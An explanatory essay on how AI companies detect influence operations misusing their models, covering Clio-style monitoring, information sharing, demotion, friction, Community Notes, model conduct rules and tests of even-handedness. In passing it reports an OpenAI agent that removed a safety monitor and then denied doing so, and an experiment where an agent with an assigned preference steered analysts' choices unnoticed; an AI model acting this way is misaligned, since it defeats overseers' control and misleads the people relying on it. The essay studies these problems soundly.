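
Clio's accuracy on the ordinary topics was above 92% in every language, while guessing would have scored about 5%. It did worse on worrying topics, such as drug manufacturing, partly because Claude was evasive about them and some of the categories overlapped. These are good results, but they measure how well Clio recognises a conversation's topic, not how well it finds coordinated abuse. Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, which may have made them tidier and easier for another Claude model to sort.

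A spam network provides better evidence that Clio can find abuse. Clio grouped together a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a shop owner might ask for the same thing. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were automated and working together, and banned them. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also caught several schemes that a search for repeated text would have missed because their wording varied.

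The propaganda office would be harder to find this way. If it split its 1,600 translations among 100 of the service's million accounts, as before, a random sample of a million translations would include about 100 from the office. Those would probably be grouped with everyone else's in a huge cluster labelled something like "translate news articles". The spam network stood out because its accounts shared an unusual topic as well as an ordinary task. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't find a single extreme case of misuse, and that failing to find a pattern doesn't prove it isn't there.

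Clio can also expose mistakes in narrower filters. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying Claude considered it. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players' lists of their characters' weapons and combat scores. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Claude's ratings are imperfect, but they had agreed well with human ratings on a smaller set. Used this way, wider monitoring helps innocent customers by showing a company where its filters wrongly flag them.

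### Sharing between companies

In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic published a report on an operation that had used Claude. OpenAI used the report to link that operation to the people behind A2Z. Each company had records of only part of the activity, so neither could have made the connection alone.

Companies also share information before they publish it. When Anthropic shuts down an operation, it usually gives other companies indicators such as web addresses, account names and server identifiers. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan tweets concerned someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier abuse. A customer banned by one company may also move to a competitor, which has no reason to be suspicious unless somebody warns it.

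A more formal arrangement exists through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company set up in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared material such as collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules, and that the process protects trade secrets and complies with competition law.

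The agreement is poorly suited to misuse that looks ordinary. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, but the propaganda office only pays for translations. The Forum's descriptions mention chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers but not influence operations. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent said they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Such theft threatens their own businesses, so they have an obvious reason to cooperate. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that companies still needed clearer frameworks and legal protections to share information responsibly.

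When companies share information, they also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a translator to an influence operation, the translator could lose access to several services at once and might not know which company to complain to.

### Operations that stay in pieces

Outputs are stronger evidence when they can be linked, so a careful operator tries to keep them separate, most simply by using several accounts. The people who impersonated the Iranian activist shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic still connected them, partly because they used the same AI agent with the same written instructions, and because at least four of them worked for the exiled group's official media.

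That approach fails when part of the work happens elsewhere. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image prompts. Claude couldn't produce the images, so Anthropic thinks he probably took the prompts to another company's model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned to ChatGPT after a ban and also used other companies' tools to make videos. In such cases, the second company may receive only a request that looks harmless, such as one for a picture of a crowd.

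A refusal can also stop a company from seeing what an operation does next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but a few weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. If the user had not come back, OpenAI would not have learned that the plan had gone ahead. The wider programme also used private copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers never saw the requests.

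Some records are also unavailable by agreement. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio because it has promised not to retain their data. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such a promise, but it would also make misuse by a dishonest customer harder to detect.

Even when investigators have records from both sides, they may not be able to link them. One X account posted both one of the China-linked cartoons about American tariffs and pictures of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", which was sensible because anyone can copy a picture.

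### The cost to everyone else

The case for wider monitoring is that without it, a company would have to either tolerate the propaganda office or refuse translations to everybody. Software can also do most of the reading. Hierarchical summarisation points a reviewer to a few relevant interactions, so they don't need to browse a customer's whole history.

Nearly everyone whose conversations the software scans has done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, so at that rate a search of a million conversations would include about 100,000 of these. The researchers acknowledge that some users may find such a system invasive and therefore trust AI assistants less. Someone who wants advice about a debt or an illness might then decide not to ask.

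A wider window usually also requires a company to keep data longer. The sequential test needed about four months of translations to catch the office, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days couldn't run it on stored text. It could delete the translations and keep only a running score for each account, which is a single number. But then neither a reviewer nor a customer who wanted to appeal would have anything to check the score against.

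Appeals are difficult when the evidence is a pattern. A customer banned as part of a network has to dispute a resemblance to other people's accounts rather than argue about a single message, and the company can't show those accounts without exposing their owners' conversations. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups, which is wise because with 3% of conversations in the wrong place, a group of 10,000 would include about 300 that didn't clearly belong.

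Political work is especially likely to attract suspicion, because ordinary campaigners coordinate too. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics, voting and democratic participation, then ran Clio on them to look for unknown dangers. Many of the conversations came from people who wanted to understand the political system or needed help with academic research. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this, so the removals weren't errors, but campaigning is lawful and most of it is harmless.

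Governments can use similar methods against their critics. Anthropic banned an account, apparently connected to a commercial surveillance company, that had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. An AI company that builds a good tool for finding suspicious patterns among its own customers may be pressed to use it to search for other things. The civil liberties experts and others whom Anthropic consulted about Clio asked about government access to its data.

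Clio addresses these concerns by removing private information in layers. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share of items with identifying information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the summaries, and to none in the descriptions of groups. A model did the checking, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 difficult examples. Clio also doesn't analyse conversations by geography.

These layers work well in tests but don't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy can mathematically ensure that a result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. They also warn that several layers might fail on the same conversation, and that an anonymous description could still reveal something sensitive about a community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private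 information from such summaries.

The larger limitation is that Anthropic turns off two of the layers when it uses Clio to look for abuse. Clio then keeps small groups and skips the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid because the searches are meant to find particular people. A minimum number of accounts per group would have hidden GTG-54002, which ran seventy news sites from one account. Customers' privacy in these searches depends on Anthropic's rules about which employees may see the results and how long the company keeps them, and customers can't check whether anyone breaks them.

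## Acting on reach, context and the model's own conduct

Monitoring is meant to find the propaganda office so that a company can close its account. The company can also leave the account open and change how far its posts spread, what readers see next to them, or how the model writes. Some of these measures work without anyone deciding which posts are harmful, which helps when the posts look harmless.

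### Individual posts as the wrong unit

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators have focused on the wrong unit. They tend to picture moderation as an online court, where moderators apply rules to one post at a time and the author can appeal. Douek calls this picture "misleading and incomplete" and wants the law to address the decisions that come before any single case.

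A classifier's threshold is one such decision. Suppose a badly chosen threshold makes a platform wrongly remove a million posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and every appeal succeeds. The platform restores 30,000 posts, leaves 970,000 down, and makes the same mistakes next month. Douek proposes that platforms publish their moderation plans, submit to audits, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying.

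Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, answered her in an essay excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), objecting that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not. The objection is fair, since almost any complaint about a platform can be described as systemic.

Appeals are also worth having for practical reasons, though Douek is right that they aren't enough on their own. If a company wrongly links a translator to an influence operation, the translator wants a reason and a way to get the account back, and an annual audit provides neither. Appeals also help fix the system, because a sudden run of successful ones is a good sign that a threshold is wrong.

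### Demotion

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg published a long note on how Facebook would govern content. Packt Hub, a technology news site, quotes his concern that people "engage disproportionately" with sensational and provocative posts when platforms leave them unchecked. He wrote that engagement rises as a post gets close to breaking the rules, wherever Facebook draws the line, so stricter rules would only move the problem. He proposed demotion, which means leaving a post up but showing it to fewer people. In *Why Zuckerberg’s “Independent Governance and Oversight” board is not gonna fly*, AlgorithmWatch dismissed his plan for outside oversight but thought some of his other ideas were at least worth discussing.

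The penalty has to be large enough to remove the incentive to be provocative. If posts near the line attract four times as much engagement as ordinary ones, and the platform distributes posts in proportion to engagement, it has to cut their distribution by more than 75% before they reach fewer people than ordinary ones.

Demotion seems to reduce viewing. YouTube started recommending fewer borderline videos in January 2019. By the end of that year, it reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline. The figure also leaves out viewing through searches and subscriptions, so total viewing of these videos probably fell by less.

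The Verge reported in 2022 that a ranking fault had for months stopped Facebook from properly demoting posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation, and that views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. This implies that demotion had been preventing up to 23% of the views the posts would have received without it. Meta said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics.

Meta later retreated from part of Zuckerberg's idea. In January 2025 it said it had been demoting too many posts that its software predicted might break the rules, and that it would drop most of these demotions.

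The strongest objection to demotion is that it is hard to contest. Authors can see when a platform has removed a post, but they can't easily tell whether a post with few likes was demoted or just unpopular. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to give reasons for demoting a post as well as for removing it. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the act by restricting the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining why, but Mekić had to discover the restriction before he could challenge it.

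Demotion can reduce repetition, as YouTube's limits for teenagers do, and it suits posts that are harmful only in quantity. It does little about tone laundering, because the platform still needs a classifier to pick out the posts, and a polite proposal to take away the Orlish vote would still score low and reach its full audience. In principle, demotion could also limit misleading framing. In the study of vaccine headlines, crowd ratings could predict a headline's effect, so Facebook could have used them to demote the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death. But Facebook would then have been quietly hiding an accurate news report, which seems worse than hiding it openly.

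### Friction

Friction means making something slightly harder to do, usually for everyone, without judging what they post. It suits WhatsApp, which can't read users' encrypted messages or run a classifier on them. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been through a long chain of forwards. The company soon reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%. We can't tell from that figure how many of the lost messages were harmful, and some were presumably jokes and prayers. People could also still get around the limit by copying and pasting.

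Friction can also make people read more. In 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to share an unopened article if they wanted to read it first. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share them. The prompt would help with a story like the *Tribune*'s, where the article was more careful than its headline, but not with the story about the Orlish baker, because the article itself leaves out the parking fines.

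A cap on group invitations targets coordination, so moderators don't have to read any posts. In the Stop the Steal groups, 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations, or about 100 times the average each. If Facebook had capped everyone at ten times the average, and no other inviters had sent more than that, total invitations would have fallen by 27%. However, organisers could get around a cap by recruiting more people to send invitations or opening more accounts, and Facebook did have limits on invitations while those groups were growing.

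A cap would also slow down the tenants' association organising its rent strike, because the rule ignores content. This drawback is fairly minor, since the tenants can still post and recruit. Like demotion, friction leaves the wording of a post unchanged.

### Notes that add context

Community Notes, a system on X, is meant to supply what a misleading post leaves out. Volunteer contributors write short notes, and other contributors rate whether they are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta began testing its own version in the United States in 2025.

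X publishes the formula. In its basic form, the software predicts how contributor u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is an overall average, and iᵤ is how generously the contributor rates notes. The software places contributors and notes on a scale that often resembles left and right, and fᵤfₙ captures agreement due to shared viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of all viewpoints. X generally shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

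Suppose that μ is 0.3, all contributors are equally generous, and there are two camps. Someone adds the note "The arrest was for unpaid parking fines" to the story about the baker, and both camps give it an average of 0.9 out of 1. Its iₙ is 0.6, so X shows it. Someone else adds the note "This spending was wasteful" to a post about heating subsidies, and one camp gives it 1.0 and the other 0.1. The software attributes most of the difference to viewpoint, which leaves an iₙ of 0.25, so X doesn't show it. The result is roughly the same even if the camp that likes the note is nine times as large, which raises the note's average rating to 0.91.

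Community notes reduce reposting once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts on X that received a note with similar posts that didn't. A note cut subsequent reposts by about 46%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only a little over a tenth, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts came before the note.

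Coverage is the other problem. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never appeared publicly. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably bad, so this doesn't mean that 90% of misleading posts went without a note. But if notes reached one misleading post in ten and cut its reposts by 12%, total reposts of misleading posts would fall by only about 1%. An effect this small may explain why a 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues found no clear fall in overall engagement with misleading posts when the system was introduced. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes for people to rate, which could speed up the writing but not the rating.

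Community Notes contributors can in principle respond to a post that is true but one-sided, because they can select "missing important context" as a reason for calling it misleading. A note under the *Tribune* headline could have explained how many people would be expected to die by coincidence within two weeks of a vaccination. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed social media posts to 1,810 Americans and found that they trusted simple warnings that a post was misleading less than notes that explained why.

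A note is most useful when the missing piece is one checkable fact, as it is for the baker. It is much less useful when the dispute is about emphasis. The two camps disagree about questions like whether a story about subsidies should begin with the pensioners or the budget, so the formula would tend to keep notes on them hidden. A note also belongs to one post, so it mostly can't address repetition or coordination, such as a fortieth gloomy story from the same office or a town's two newspapers having the same owner. Notes mostly can't address tone either if one camp likes what the polite post proposes.

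### What the writer has that the filter lacks

Notes and demotion deal with a text after somebody has written it. If the writer is an AI model, its developer can also train it to write fairly.

Suppose the reporter gives a chatbot the police record and asks for two sentences about the baker. The chatbot leaves out the parking fines, which are in the record. A filter that reads only those two sentences would give them the same score if the arrest had been for burglary, but the model can treat the two cases differently because it has the record.

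A filter that also received the record would have the same advantage, so the advantage comes from having the source, not from writing the summary. In practice, the model that writes a summary always has the source, but a moderator who sees the summary on social media usually doesn't.

A model that has the relevant information may still use it unfairly. In Giannouris and colleagues' experiment, models were given all six facts and still put the favourable ones first when the task was to win a customer. A slant can also come from training, in which case it wouldn't be visible in the source or the instructions.

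### Rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave and the character and values it wants Claude to have. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the table also uses OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) for the rules on misleading people.

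| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading with true statements | Forbids deliberately creating false impressions, including through technically true statements | By default, no withholding of facts that would materially change the user's understanding (2025) |
| Selective emphasis | Allowed out of kindness, but not in order to mislead | Forbidden as a way to pursue an agenda of the model's own (2025) |
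| Political questions | Balanced information and neutral terms by default, without false balance | An objective approach by default (2026) |
| Requests for one side of an argument | Allowed, since a persuasive essay isn't a statement of Claude's own view | Allowed if the user or developer asks explicitly (2026) |

The two approaches overlap a great deal. Anthropic's rule on selective emphasis lets Claude stress to someone whose pet died of a treatable illness how much they cared, but Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. OpenAI's 2026 revision is stricter about guessing what users want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't infer that someone wants a slanted answer from what it thinks they would like to hear. This applies directly to the man with the theory about prime numbers, who never asked the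 chatbot to take his side.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. That matters for framing, where most cases are difficult because any summary has to leave something out, and a rule against misleading omissions doesn't specify which facts a reader can do without.

### Whether models follow the rules

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports a similar admission from OpenAI. Constantin also notes that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

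*SpecEval* (2025) tested this more systematically. It turned more than 100 published rules into test prompts, gave them to 16 models from six developers, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. A company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge, yet compliance differed between developers by up to 20 percentage points. The rules covered all kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well models obey the rules on framing.

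Anthropic tests a model for political balance by giving it pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative, and checking whether both get the same quality of help. According to Fortune (2025), the aim is for competing views to receive "equal depth". Comparing two answers makes sense because a lukewarm essay looks slanted only beside an enthusiastic one. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

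By October 2026 the even-handedness figure for Anthropic's latest models was 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This agrees with Anthropic's result but hardly confirms it, because a model with a true rate of 92% would be rated even-handed on all 36 pairs about one time in twenty.

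A perfect score for even-handedness would not have hindered GTG-54002, the French network that asked for the same story with opposite slants, because an even-handed model would have written both versions equally well.

### Honest advice with a lean

A model can also follow the rules on honesty and still settle a question for someone. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

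The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but its earlier preferences had already largely shaped the recommendation. Those earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

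Both options were defensible, so no one had to believe anything false, and an individual analyst may have lost nothing by taking the advice. But when thousands of analysts use the same model and it favors the same option every time, their studies agree for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume the expert still makes the important decisions. Requiring the agent to present the case for both options might help, though the experiment didn't test this.

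### Users who conceal their purpose

Rules for a model's conduct work best against slants that the model itself introduces. They can also limit some of the harm that builds through repetition, because a chatbot that declines to flatter the man with the prime numbers on the first day will have less flattery to build on by the third week. A model can notice contempt beneath polite wording and refuse to polish it. These rules help little when a user hides the purpose of work that the model does in good faith.

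When the propaganda office sends in its story about heating subsidies, the honest response is to translate it faithfully. Making it more cheerful would break the rules. The 2025 Model Spec forbids using OpenAI's models for "scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that this part is unchanged. But the Model Spec also says that a model working inside another company's software has "no way of knowing" how its answers relate to what the final reader sees.

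Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best for all of them together. Claude should refuse to give instructions for making a dangerous weapon even if nearly all the senders are merely curious. Nearly everyone who asks for a translation of a paragraph about heating subsidies is a journalist, a student or someone with relatives in Russia, and the harm from the rest is small, so Claude should translate it, even though the office will get its translation too.
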